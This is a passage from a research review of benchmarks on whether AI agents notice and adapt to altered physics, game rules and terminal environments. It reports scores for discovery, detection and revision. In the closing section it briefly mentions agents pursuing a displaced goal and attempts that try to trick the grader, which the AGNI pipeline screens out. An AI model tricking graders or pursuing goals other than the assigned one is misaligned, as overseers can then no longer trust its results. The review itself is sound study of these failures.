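Many agents that have accepted the new law still fail the strict standard. Astra met the weak standard in 95% of adaptive runs, and it can't have been submitting the real law in those runs, because the real law fails on the altered world's data. Agents can also fail the strict standard's exact match when nothing has changed and they already have the formula. In identification tasks with the real recent relations, 97.2% of Astra's adaptive runs met the weak standard and 48.6% met the strict one. Astra may have simplified the formulas or rounded their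 constants.

The altered laws are also often more complex than the real ones. For small swings, a real pendulum's period depends on its length but not on the mass of the bob or the angle of release. The changes listed for the altered pendulum include a dependence on mass, a further power of 1.20 and an interaction between length and mass. All three probably apply at once, though the paper isn't explicit about this. Each model ran 528 episodes per protocol, which equals 44 pairs × 4 tasks × 3 attempts, so there was only one altered world for each law.

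Four observations are too few to determine an unknown formula with so many features. They are plenty for the real pendulum, because the agent already knows the formula and only has to confirm it. A solver with no knowledge of physics would also fail on the altered pendulum with four observations, so an agent's failure there does not by itself show that its knowledge of real physics was the cause.

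The recent relations are a useful comparison because a model is unlikely to have memorised either version. With no limit on experiments, GPT-6 Astra did almost equally well on the real relations (100.0% weak, 19.4% strict) and the altered ones (98.6% and 16.7%). On the classic laws, its strict success was 63.3% for the real versions and 1.7% for the altered ones. The large gap appears where the model could remember the real answer, so memory may have helped it with the real laws without harming it on the altered ones. But the researchers altered the two collections in different ways, so the comparison is imperfect.

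The identification tasks give better evidence of a burden among the weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna met the weak standard in 95.0% of tasks with the real classic laws and 45.0% with the altered ones. It was shown both formulas, so it didn't have to invent anything. With no data, it passed 86.7% of the real-law tasks and 1.7% of the altered ones, so its default guess was nearly always the real law. Four observations changed its answer in fewer than half of the altered worlds. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus had similar gaps.

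This looks like reversion, but the scores alone don't show the cause. Luna may have chosen the familiar law despite the data, or failed to work out what each formula predicted and fallen back on its default. Some failures may also have been invalid answers. As in the arithmetic tests, it would help to know how many wrong answers were the default one.

### A control that could measure the burden

To find out whether prior knowledge does harm, researchers would need to compare how agents handle the same altered law with and without that knowledge. *SCIGAME* has the altered laws, and the neutral names in *PHYSGYM* would hide which law the agent is studying. Combining the two would give four conditions, with a real or an altered law under familiar or neutral names.

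If familiarity with the real law interferes with finding an altered one, agents should find the altered law more often when its variables have neutral names. The names should make little difference if the altered law is harder only because it is more complex. If agents benefit from remembering the real law, they should find it less often when the familiar names are removed. Neutral names also remove useful hints, such as that a distance can't be negative, and this loss could hide a small interference effect.

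The altered laws should also be about as simple as the originals. One of the changes that Zhao and colleagues list for Coulomb's law, making the force fall with r instead of r², would work on its own. The formula has the same inputs and number of terms, and two accurate measurements at different distances would show that the familiar exponent is wrong. If an agent still submitted the inverse-square law after seeing those measurements, neither complexity nor a lack of data would be a good explanation.

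## Simulated physics altered without telling the agent

Asking an agent to find a law tells it that there is one to find. An agent at work usually gets no such notice. If someone swaps the kitchen appliances overnight, the agent has to notice that the soup is colder than it should be and decide to investigate before it can work out the new rule.

### Noticing a change before explaining it

A warning affects how much an odd event should count. Suppose an agent puts the odds that a law of its world has changed at 1 to 999. It then sees a ball start rolling by itself. Suppose this is 50 times as likely under a changed law as under the ordinary ones, where the agent might have overlooked a slope. By Bayes' rule,

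posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/999) × 50 ≈ 0.05,

so the agent should still think that it probably overlooked something. If a researcher has warned it that the laws may be altered and it starts from even odds, the same event gives odds of 50 to 1. An agent without the warning can reasonably doubt that one odd event means much. But a follow-up test is often cheap, and an agent that skips it may never find out.

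Research on agents in unfamiliar worlds separated detecting a change from adapting to it before language-model agents became common. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) made this distinction using the video game Angry Birds with altered physics. They point out that detection is trivial when the old solution stops working, because the agent only has to notice the failure. Changes are harder to detect when no task depends on them. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) considers changes in an object's mass, friction or bounciness, which are not visible until the object interacts with something.

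Language-model agents often miss changes even when they have a task to complete. Singh and colleagues found that agents in command-line tasks often saw evidence of a change but failed to diagnose its cause. In 36.3% of eligible episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments of their environment before and after a change.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scored the detection of rule changes separately from other tasks. Agents explored small grid worlds and then had to predict hidden parts of a scene, plan a route to a target arrangement, or name the moment when a rule changed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.2% on prediction, 55.8% on planning and 19.8% on detecting changes, although it had been told that a change would come. The three tasks have different scoring rules, so the gap alone doesn't prove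 much. But across six models, prediction and planning scores correlated strongly with scores on a software-repair benchmark (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90), while detection scores correlated only weakly (0.26). Six models is a small sample, but this suggests that detecting changes is partly a separate skill.

### A room with no assignment

LongChang, a framework for free exploration built by Yang and colleagues, places an agent in a simulated room with balls, boxes and coloured floor tiles. The prompt opens with "Explore freely and report what you learn" and lists the available actions. The agent can push, throw, hold and release objects, wait, and build tools, such as a pendulum to check whether gravity is tilted. In each of up to 100 turns, it writes a note with an observation and a reason, then acts.

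One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. In Scene 3, for example, an object of mass m falls with acceleration g/√m, so an object of mass 4 falls with half the acceleration of an object of mass 1. In Scene 12, balls swap colours when they touch.

At the end, the agent writes a report that may contain only interpretations already in its notes. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, compares the report with the true law and the full record of the run. A discovery has to pass two checks:

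- The law must be correct, including which objects it affects, what triggers it, and any constants that the agent could have measured.
- The recorded experiments must support every claim in the report at the level of certainty stated.

The colour-swapping scene illustrates the second condition. When a red ball hits a blue one, both change colour, and a second collision changes them back. The balls could be exchanging colours, or each collision could be turning red balls blue and blue balls red. GPT-6 Astra tested this by colliding two red balls. Both stayed red, as expected if balls exchange colours, whereas the other rule would have turned both blue.

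### One model with discoveries and eleven without

GPT-6 Astra was the only model to make a discovery in the altered rooms, with a discovery rate of 16.7%. The table shows how often each model's reports passed each check, how many of its reports on the ordinary room the judge rejected, and how many turns it used on average.

| Model | Correct law (%) | Supported report (%) | Rejected reports on the ordinary room | Turns used |
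|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0 | 97.6 | 0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0 | 85.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1 | 0.0 | 2 | 42.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1 | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3 | 91.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1 | 87.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 38.1 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0 | 26.7 |
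| Grok 4.7 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 1 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 | 45.6 |

The percentages fit three runs per scene, or 42 runs per model in the altered rooms, so Astra made seven discoveries. A model that made none in 42 runs could still have a true discovery rate of up to about 7%, so the zeros don't show that the other models can't make these discoveries.

These results also don't show that the other models noticed nothing. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law as often as Astra made discoveries, but none of its reports passed the check for whether claims were supported. A single unjustified claim fails a report, and a model that explores for 86 turns probably has more to claim than one that stops after 11. A short report of ordinary observations can pass this check without mentioning the altered law, which may be how Gemini 3.7 Flash got its 19.0%.

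The correctness check is also strict. In a room where red balls attract each other, an Astra report showed that the tested balls did so, but not how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. The discovery rate counts such partial findings as failures, even though the agent had clearly noticed something. A separate score for whether a report mentions the anomaly at all would measure noticing more directly.

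Yang and colleagues used no human annotation, so nobody has checked the judge's verdicts against human judgments. The judge comes from the same developer as Astra, and Astra reviewed the tools that all the models designed. Neither fact proves bias, but adding a second judge from another developer would have been a simple precaution.

### An anomaly in the middle of another plan

In Scene 15, a constant force pushes the red ball north. Whenever the agent pushes or throws any movable object, the force stops for ten seconds. An agent that experimented by launching something every few seconds would therefore never see the force act. In one run, Astra saw the red ball stop after a push and wrongly inferred that no lasting force acted on it.

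Yang and colleagues compare two runs that began with the same scene and prompt. Astra was holding the blue ball, ready for a collision test, when the red ball began to move. Astra postponed the test, measured how long the red ball took to restart, and pushed the blue ball to see whether that also reset the delay. It did, and Astra worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests and never investigated it.

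The researchers chose these two runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often either model behaves this way. Astra's reported discovery rate for Scene 15 is only 33.3%, or one run in three.

People also miss things when they are busy with a plan. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, students analysed made-up data on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a gorilla. According to *The data-hypothesis conversation*, students without assigned hypotheses were almost five times as likely to see it as those given three to test. Critics objected that the assignment deliberately misdirected the students' attention. That objection is relevant to Scene 15 because Gemini's own test plan could have had the same effect. Infants seem to do the opposite. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* describes an experiment by Stahl and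 Feigenson in which 11-month-olds explored an object more after it appeared to break a physical rule.

### What helped Astra

The researchers also varied the conditions for Astra. The numbers of runs below follow from the percentages.

| Condition | Discoveries (%) | Runs out of 42 | Turns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns, with tools | 16.7 | 7 | 39.3 |
| Stated task, warning and a clue about the scene | 28.6 | 12 | 30.9 |
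| Up to 500 turns | 14.3 | 6 | 41.4 |
| No tool-building | 4.8 | 2 | 38.7 |

Stating the task and giving a clue produced five more discoveries in fewer turns. Unlike the students' hypotheses, the clue directed Astra's attention to the anomaly. But Astra still failed in 30 of 42 runs, so noticing the anomaly can't be its only difficulty. Some of the laws are hard to identify even for an agent that is looking for them.

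Raising the turn limit made no real difference because Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with questions unresolved. Building tools appears to help. However, Astra built a working tool in only 11 of its 45 runs across all scenes, and GLM-5.3 built one in every run but made no discoveries. With so few runs, differences of five discoveries could also be partly due to chance.

### False discoveries in an ordinary room

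The room with ordinary physics serves as a control, since an agent that reported a strange law in every room would never miss an altered one. Across the twelve models, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports on this room (36.1%). The share that invented a law may be lower, because the judge also rejected reports that gave unsupported explanations of ordinary physics.

DeepSeek Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it after an equal push. The tile was only decoration. The ball was already moving before each push, so different starting speeds could explain the extra distance. A fair comparison would have started the ball from rest each time.

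GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each had all three of their reports rejected, while five models, including Claude Opus 5, had none rejected. Claude Opus 5's correct laws are therefore less likely to have been lucky guesses from a model that reports anomalies everywhere. However, three runs per model are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Agents also need to recognise when a surprising result is wrong. In *InquiTree* (2026), researchers planted plausible but false results in simulated studies and counted a false result as spotted if the agent immediately repeated the study. Agents were more inclined to repeat studies when results were less reliable, but the paper concludes that giving them more context doesn't ensure that they catch false results. The added context may even lead them to prefer a coherent story.

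### Never looking where the anomaly is

The agent in Scene 15 could see the anomaly, but an agent can also miss one by choosing experiments that never reveal it. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, asked two models to find an equation with three inputs. The output fell smoothly as one input increased, except for a narrow peak covering 7% of that input's range. The models didn't know about the peak, and the starting data didn't include it. Over 12 rounds, they proposed equations and chose two new measurements per round.

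Random measurements would have hit the peak region in about 82% of trials (1 − 0.93²⁴ ≈ 0.82). Claude Sonnet 5.5 hit it in 19 of 32 trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in only one.

The method of comparing equations helps explain this. In each round, the models saw their earlier equations ranked by the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = χ² + k ln N,

where χ² measures the misfit, k is the number of adjustable parameters, N is the number of measurements, and lower scores are better. With 20 measurements, a peak with an adjustable height, centre and width adds 3 ln 20, or about 9. If no measurement lies in the peak region, the extra term barely improves the fit, so smooth curves win. GPT-6.1-Sol then tended to measure where its leading curves disagreed most, but they nearly agreed across the gap that hid the peak. It spent most of its trials trying to separate curves that differed by less than the measurement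 noise.

Both models also favoured whole numbers. Sonnet missed all nine peaks that lay entirely between two of them.

Sonnet did much better when it measured several positions inside the peak region. In a larger set of 64 trials, it measured there in 32. It found the full equation in all 10 trials with three or more positions in the region, one of the five with two, and none of the 17 with one. This is partly because a single position can't determine a peak's height, centre and width. Sonnet may also have measured more positions because it already suspected a peak. Still, the results suggest that Sonnet could often explain the anomaly but had more trouble finding it in time. The models couldn't run code, and agents that can might search more evenly.

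### Rejecting a theory without replacing it

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) teaches the agent a false theory, then tells it that something needs explaining but not that the theory is false. The simulated world has 36 visible objects in five areas and comes to a halt at the end of every 24-step cycle. The agent has to explain the halt and predict the result of a new intervention, using at most 200 actions that count against its budget.

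In an introduction, the agent learns that every object is a separate individual with its own rate of work, which is true of the objects there. Elsewhere, several objects can be one individual without the agent being told, and each individual acts only once per step. Three machines that share an individual take turns, so each looks idle two-thirds of the time. Late in each cycle, maintenance merges the objects into nine individuals, so most of them are idle at any given step.

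The agent can explain what it sees in each area by a local cause. For instance, it might suppose that two machines that never run together share a power supply. To find the real law, the agent has to combine evidence from several areas and stop treating each object as an individual.

When eleven models had to do this without help, they rejected the taught rule in their notes in an average of 46.1% of episodes. Claude Opus 5 rejected it in every episode that counted, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none. No model in the standard set-up proposed the hidden identity that some objects share. When models did reject the rule, they usually did so without the full evidence the designers thought necessary. Of all 512 episodes, including those with help, only 11 contained the complete evidence for any of the three planned revisions of the theory, and the models stated the revision in only six of those.

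In some episodes, the researchers supplied a document describing the general form of the hidden law. The agents then intervened 14.8 times per episode instead of 5.0, but they established only about one more of the world's 18 findings. No system exactly predicted the new intervention within 200 actions. Claude Fable 5.1 did so once, when it had 600 actions, the document, and a collated record of the evidence.

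These scores are better supported than LongChang's because the researchers compared their judge with three human experts on 51 examples. Cohen's kappa for whether an agent's notes stated a given idea was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. No human volunteers have tried the task, so it is unclear how hard people would find it.

Two runs in the same world failed in different ways. Gemini 3.6 Flash made no interventions and attributed the halt to a threshold it never tested. GPT-5.6 Sol made ten interventions, found and corrected a flaw in its own comparison, and then extended its explanation beyond what its experiments established.

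## Survival and grid games with changed mechanics

An agent can stop after exploring a simulated room and writing its report, but in a survival game it has to use what it has learned at every step, while it gets hungry and creatures attack it. After working out that stone yields diamonds, for example, the agent must remember the rule, combine it with other changed rules in a plan, and survive long enough to carry out the plan.

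### Crafter and its altered worlds

Tang and colleagues built Mars on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The player moves around a 64 × 64 grid, sees only a small part of it, and chooses from 17 actions. The aim is to unlock 22 achievements, such as placing a table or making an iron pickaxe. Language models receive each view as text with coordinates.

The researchers changed three kinds of rule:

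- *Terrain*: where materials lie and what happens to a player who walks on them. Trees may grow beside sand, and lava may be harmless.
- *Survival*: how creatures and drinks affect the player. Cows may shoot arrows, and eating a zombie may restore health.
- *Recipes*: what each block yields, which tool it requires, and what the player needs to build things.

Besides searching the tree of prerequisites, they took several precautions to keep each world playable. They added no new objects and gave every tool a use. If one event could lower the player's health, another had to be able to raise it. They also wrote programs to check that the player could physically reach every material and that supplies would last until the final achievement.

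Skilled Crafter players tried the seven altered worlds used in the main tests. After five episodes of practice, they earned rewards of 16 to 18, at one point per achievement. The worlds are therefore learnable, at least for people who know the original game well.

### One altered chain of recipes

The table compares ordinary Crafter with the world in which only the recipes changed.

| Block or object | Ordinary Crafter | Altered recipes |
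|---|---|---|
| Tree | Wood, by hand | Stone, with an iron pickaxe |
| Grass | Sometimes a sapling, by hand | Wood, by hand |
| Stone | Stone, with a wooden pickaxe | Diamond, by hand |
| Coal | Coal, with a wooden pickaxe | Iron, with a wooden pickaxe |
| Diamond | Diamond, with an iron pickaxe | Coal, by hand |
| Table | Costs 2 wood | Costs 2 diamonds |
| Furnace | Costs 4 stone | Costs 4 iron |

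Suppose the player wants a stone pickaxe, which takes one wood and one stone in both worlds. In ordinary Crafter, the player gets wood from trees, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe and mines some stone. In the altered world the route is much longer:

1. Mine two stone blocks by hand, which gives two diamonds, and place a table with them.
2. Mine grass for three pieces of wood, and use one to make a wooden pickaxe.
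3. Use the wooden pickaxe on five coal blocks to get five pieces of iron.
4. Mine a diamond block by hand to get coal.
5. Make an iron pickaxe from one wood, one coal and one iron.
6. Use the iron pickaxe on a tree to get stone.
7. Place a furnace with the other four pieces of iron, then make the stone pickaxe from the remaining wood and the stone.

The iron pickaxe now comes before the stone one. An agent that reverts to the original rules will start by going to a tree, where it gets nothing because it has no iron pickaxe. It can learn from this failure that the old method doesn't work, but not that wood now comes from grass.

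Some achievements became easier. Collecting a diamond is the last and hardest step in ordinary Crafter, but in the changed version it takes one action with bare hands, and one of the tested agents did it more often than in the original.

### Scores by kind of change

Tang and colleagues compared four agents that used an early-2024 version of GPT-4. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion adds written reflections on past attempts. Skill Library stores plans that worked. The researchers' own method, Induction from Reflection, also makes the model write down the rules it infers. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that some mechanics differed from Minecraft's, but not which ones.

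For comparison, the researchers also trained DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent, for a million steps in each world. (A DreamerV3 agent trained only in ordinary Crafter scored much lower in every altered world.) The table shows average reward, which is one point per achievement plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost.

| What changed | ReAct | Reflexion | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection | DreamerV3 |
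|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Recipes | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and recipes | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival and recipes | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

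These scores come from a version of GPT-4 that developers have long since replaced. Among the single changes, new recipes hurt the language-model agents the most, while new terrain hurt them very little. But each row describes only one world. Skill Library scored higher with both new terrain and new recipes (5.5) than with new recipes alone (1.5), so the details of a world can matter as much as the kind of change.

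Skill Library scored low because it reused a wrong plan that had apparently worked. In the recipe world, its stored plans for collecting wood said to mine a tree. Tang and colleagues infer that the agent had mined grass by accident, received wood, and saved the plan it had meant to follow.

### Learning rules from failed predictions

A method that learns from its mistakes should avoid this trap. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, built an agent that predicts whether each action will succeed and then compares the prediction with what happened. It learns in four steps:

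1. It collects the actions whose outcome the language model predicted wrongly.
2. The model reads the recent history and writes candidate rules, such as "making an item fails if no table is nearby". It also records what each item requires and where things are.
3. The model turns these into short Python functions.
4. The agent keeps a limited number of functions that together correct as many wrong predictions as possible.

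If D_r is the set of wrong predictions that rule r would have corrected, the last step looks for a set of rules R that maximises

|⋃ D_r| over all r in R, with |R| ≤ l,

where l is the limit. The agent adds rules one at a time, always choosing the one that corrects the most remaining errors. Suppose rule A corrects errors 1, 2 and 3, rule B corrects 3 and 4, and rule C corrects 1 and 2. The agent keeps A, then B, and drops C because it adds nothing.

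When the agent proposes an action, the functions can override the model's prediction. If the functions predict that the action will fail, the agent receives an explanation and proposes another. Zhou and colleagues argue that the functions work better than rules in plain language, which a model may apply inconsistently when they conflict with its prior knowledge.

Over the seven altered Mars worlds, WALL-E 2.0 earned an average reward of 6.7, compared with 5.5 for an older method, Induction from Reflection. It used 5,600 steps, while DreamerV3 used a million. But the whole gain in reward over the older method came from two worlds. WALL-E 2.0 earned 10.7 compared with 8.0 in the world with new terrain, and 13.8 compared with 7.7 in the world with new survival rules. In the other five worlds, WALL-E 2.0 averaged 4.4 and the older method 4.5.

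WALL-E 2.0 also did better under the new survival rules than in ordinary Crafter, where it earned 9.5, perhaps partly because some of the changes help the player. In the changed game, zombies do no harm when they approach and are good to eat. But cows shoot arrows, and the results varied widely with how many cows started nearby.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules suit specific mechanics and can't fully capture worlds where several things change at once. Their measure of learning is also limited to predictions of whether an action succeeds or fails. By the end, the learned rules corrected 92.3% of the test-set predictions that the model had originally got wrong. But mining coal with a wooden pickaxe succeeds in both ordinary Crafter and the recipe world, where the player receives iron instead, so an agent can predict success correctly and still expect coal. An agent also can't mispredict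 an action it never tries, so a high figure doesn't mean that it knew most of the new rules.

### Rules that the player can rewrite

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are spelled out in word tiles on the board. When the tiles "wall", "is" and "stop" form a line, walls block the player, and pushing one tile out of line cancels the rule. *Baba is LLM* (2025) relates this to the distinction between mentioning a word and using it. A loose "wall" tile is only an object to push until it forms part of a rule in a complete line.

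Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024) made a simplified version of the game in *Baba Is AI*. In one puzzle, the tiles "is win" lie on the board with no object named in front of them, so nothing counts as winning yet. A wall separates the player from a door. The player has to break "wall is stop", push the "door" tile into place to make "door is win", and walk to the door. In another puzzle, the player is locked in a room and has to break "baba is you" and make "key is you" to take control of a key on the other side of the wall.

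The instruction to win stays the same, but the player can change which object satisfies it. This makes the game a good test of whether an agent follows the current rules. Because rewriting the winning condition is a legitimate move, the game is a poor test of whether an agent keeps pursuing an outcome that someone else wants.

GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models received a picture of the starting board and ten solved examples, then wrote a plan that they didn't have to carry out. GPT-4o solved all the puzzles in the four simplest sets. But when the examples showed breaking a rule and making a rule separately, all three models did badly on puzzles that required both. On the hardest puzzles, their accuracy was between 14.7% and 20.0%. Cloos and colleagues found that models sometimes referred to objects that weren't there or treated a clear path as blocked. Reversion to familiar rules doesn't explain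 these mistakes about the board.

In *Orak* (2025), a collection of video-game tests, newer models played the first level of the original game. Models without extended reasoning typically broke "wall is stop", apparently by accident, and got no further. Only three models, all reasoning or hybrid, could build a valid winning rule. *Orak* attributes the remaining difficulty largely to weak spatial reasoning.

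*Code over Words* isolates the influence of familiar meanings. Its test uses 45 positions, some with rules such as "wall is you", and compares the probabilities that a model gives to two possible next words:

ΔP = P(word that follows from the rule) − P(word that fits the usual meaning).

A negative ΔP means that the model favors the usual meaning. For Llama-3 70B, ΔP was −0.18 when the rules were written in ordinary sentences, worse than for the 8B version, but rose to +0.29 when the same rules were written as code. The larger model could evidently use the rule, but the ordinary wording made it favor the familiar answer. This test does not let the model reason before it answers, and wording alone can have large effects, as Fouilhé and colleagues found with false statements about capitals. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models generally revert more.

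The researchers teach a model to write the current rules as a program by training it on pairs of identical boards with contradictory rules. Walls block the player in one but not in the other. If the model relies only on the board's appearance, it will write the same program for both and get one wrong, so it has to use the rules.

### Learning an unfamiliar world from scratch

Unlike Baba Is You, which displays its rules, AutumnBench (Warrier et al., ICML 2026) requires the agent to learn them. Each of its 43 worlds is a small grid of coloured cells with its own rules. Some resemble plant growth or the game Nim, and 17 of the 43 involve chance. The agent first explores a world without any reward and may reset it at any time. It then takes one of three tests, on prediction, planning or change detection, so the 43 worlds give 129 tasks. In the prediction test, it chooses from six options. In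 the change-detection test, it gets full marks for reporting the first step at which the changed rule becomes visible, partial marks for a later step and none for an earlier one.

In the change-detection task, the agent's default is the old rule it has just learned during the task. It can therefore fail even if its training text did not favor that rule.

The main comparison involved 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 model. People scored higher than the models in every world and every type of task, with nearly perfect scores. However, the human score for each task is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. On a pass-or-fail task, the human score would be perfect if about five of 20 people passed. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because many online participants made little effort, but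 it exaggerates the gap between the models and a typical person. Even so, the later scores of Claude Opus 4.6 leave plenty of room for improvement.

People and models also explored differently. About 12.5% of people's actions were resets, and they reset at least once in every world. For every model, resets and waiting together made up less than 7% of actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to change one thing and compare the results. The models did this much less.

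People also waited more often, but that may be because their game ran in real time and counted inaction as waiting, whereas the models had to choose to wait. Resets are better evidence because people had to choose them too, but nobody has tested whether making models reset more would raise their scores.

The models also had trouble giving up what they had learned. In prediction tasks, a model sometimes recognised that the test contradicted a rule it had inferred earlier, then used the old rule anyway.

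### Correcting one observation

A simpler test of revision changes a fact but keeps the rules the same. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 474 games in which a model asks questions to identify something hidden, such as a set or a graph. Each game has five difficulty levels. In the counterfactual-revision condition, the model receives a false answer to its second question and a correction on the next turn.

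Suppose the model is looking for a number from 1 to 16. It asks whether the number is above 8 and is told "no", then is told that the answer should have been "yes". It has to restore the numbers from 9 to 16 and rule out those from 1 to 8, while keeping whatever it learned from its first question. The table shows the percentage of games solved. The last column is from a separate condition in which the researchers added irrelevant text to the rules and answers.

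| Model | Ordinary games | One answer corrected | Irrelevant text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 57.6 | 70.3 |

The correction lowered scores by 5 to 17 percentage points, and it hurt every model more than irrelevant text did. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to update their reasoning when the evidence changes. The models rarely ran out of turns in these games, so the wasted question probably explains little of the drop.

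Failing to follow the required answer format was much more common, and ended 316 of Gemini's games. The paper doesn't report these errors by condition, so an unexpected correction may have caused some of them. A useful control would interrupt the model with a "correction" that merely repeats a true answer.

In another condition, models received all the evidence in a game and had to identify which parts were unnecessary. Gemini discarded 83% of it, and its success rate then fell from 70.8% to 48.9%. This suggests why revision is hard, since a model that can't tell which observations support its conclusion will also struggle to work out what a correction affects.

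### Wrong expectations, weak exploration or poor planning

Tang and colleagues also ran ReAct with the complete rules in its prompt. In the world with new survival rules and recipes, this raised its reward from 1.5 to 4.9, so not knowing the rules had lowered its reward by about 3.4 points. In ordinary Crafter, with that game's rules supplied, ReAct scored 7.9, which is 3.0 points higher than in the altered world with the rules supplied.

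Some of those 3.0 points may be due to the world being harder, since the player there needs a sapling before it can drink. But DreamerV3 earned 9.6 in the same world and 11.5 in ordinary Crafter, so the world isn't much harder for an agent with enough practice. ReAct probably also had trouble applying the rules it was given.

ReAct earned 7.9 in ordinary Crafter, at least 8 points below what skilled people earned in the altered worlds, so the largest shortfall is not due to changed rules. Its short memory may be part of the reason. It held at most the last ten steps or about 3,900 tokens, and an agent with so little memory can discover a rule and forget it before needing it.

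Wrong expectations can also lower an agent's reward. When the researchers added the rules of ordinary Crafter to the prompt, ReAct's reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8 in the recipe world but hardly changed in the ordinary game. A written reminder of the old rules may affect a model more than its own memory of them, so this result doesn't show how much such expectations lowered reward in the main tests.

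Expectations and exploration are also hard to separate, because an agent that trusts the old rules won't try the actions that would disprove them. In the recipe world, the agent using Induction from Reflection didn't try to mine diamond blocks because it had no iron pickaxe, so it missed the rule that mining them with bare hands gives coal. When it once mined one by accident, it wrote down that diamond blocks give diamonds. After five episodes, its notes covered at most 28% of the true rules.

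In another case, the agent correctly explained that a table now requires diamonds, then made a new plan that began with gathering more wood for the table. Because it had just stated the rule, neither ignorance nor weak exploration explains the mistake. This is the clearest instance in these games of the habit described in the kitchen example, but Tang and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

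In AutumnBench, the models failed to revise rules they had learned minutes earlier, and in the question games they failed to revise a false answer they had received one turn before, so wrong expectations from training text can't explain all of the failures. For Mars, the evidence suggests that GPT-4's largest problem was general weakness at planning and play, followed by failure to discover the new rules, and that expectations from training made the second problem worse.

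## The same assignment in a changed environment

The altered survival games changed many rules at once, and the agents weren't good at the ordinary game either. Researchers can instead test one assignment by breaking a single thing that a successful attempt relied on, while keeping the instruction and the test for success the same. As with the swapped stove and refrigerator, a failure can have several causes. The agent may have failed to diagnose the change, followed a familiar distraction, or pursued a goal other than the assigned one (a displaced goal).

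### Breaking one assumption

Singh and colleagues did this for agents that work in a computer terminal, where they type commands and read the output. Their pipeline, AGNI, identifies an assumption behind a successful run and makes it false. GPT-5.5 fills every model role in the pipeline:

1. It attempts the ordinary task eight times. The task stays in the set only if at least one attempt passes.
2. It reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them that the instruction doesn't guarantee. These concern what the agent will find, which tools work, what it has permission to do, and how the system responds.
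3. It proposes changes that each make one assumption false, builds the most promising ones, and writes an adapted solution for each.
4. In the changed environment, the adapted solution must pass and the original solution must fail. GPT-5.5 must also pass at least one of eight new attempts.
5. It reads the new attempts. Every successful one must show that the agent adapted, and none may try to trick the grader.

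In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it with the server. Agents usually start the server with "nohup", a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. In the changed environment, "nohup" fails to launch the server, but the server still starts without it. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, dropped "nohup" and passed all three tests. In another run, it kept trying commands that included "nohup" and failed all three.

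The final collection has 345 pairs of tasks from three existing benchmarks. Seven models made five attempts at each version. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed in the ordinary environment and then in the changed one.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 / 74.5 | 93.2 / 71.7 | 88.8 / 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 / 61.9 | 65.0 / 39.5 | 75.9 / 46.6 |
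| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 / 74.7 | 83.6 / 58.3 | 73.8 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 / 74.2 | 70.2 / 49.3 | 66.0 / 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 / 29.4 | 52.7 / 17.6 | 28.0 / 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 / 35.5 | 48.3 / 16.6 | 40.0 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 / 23.6 | 32.4 / 10.3 | 21.1 / 6.9 |

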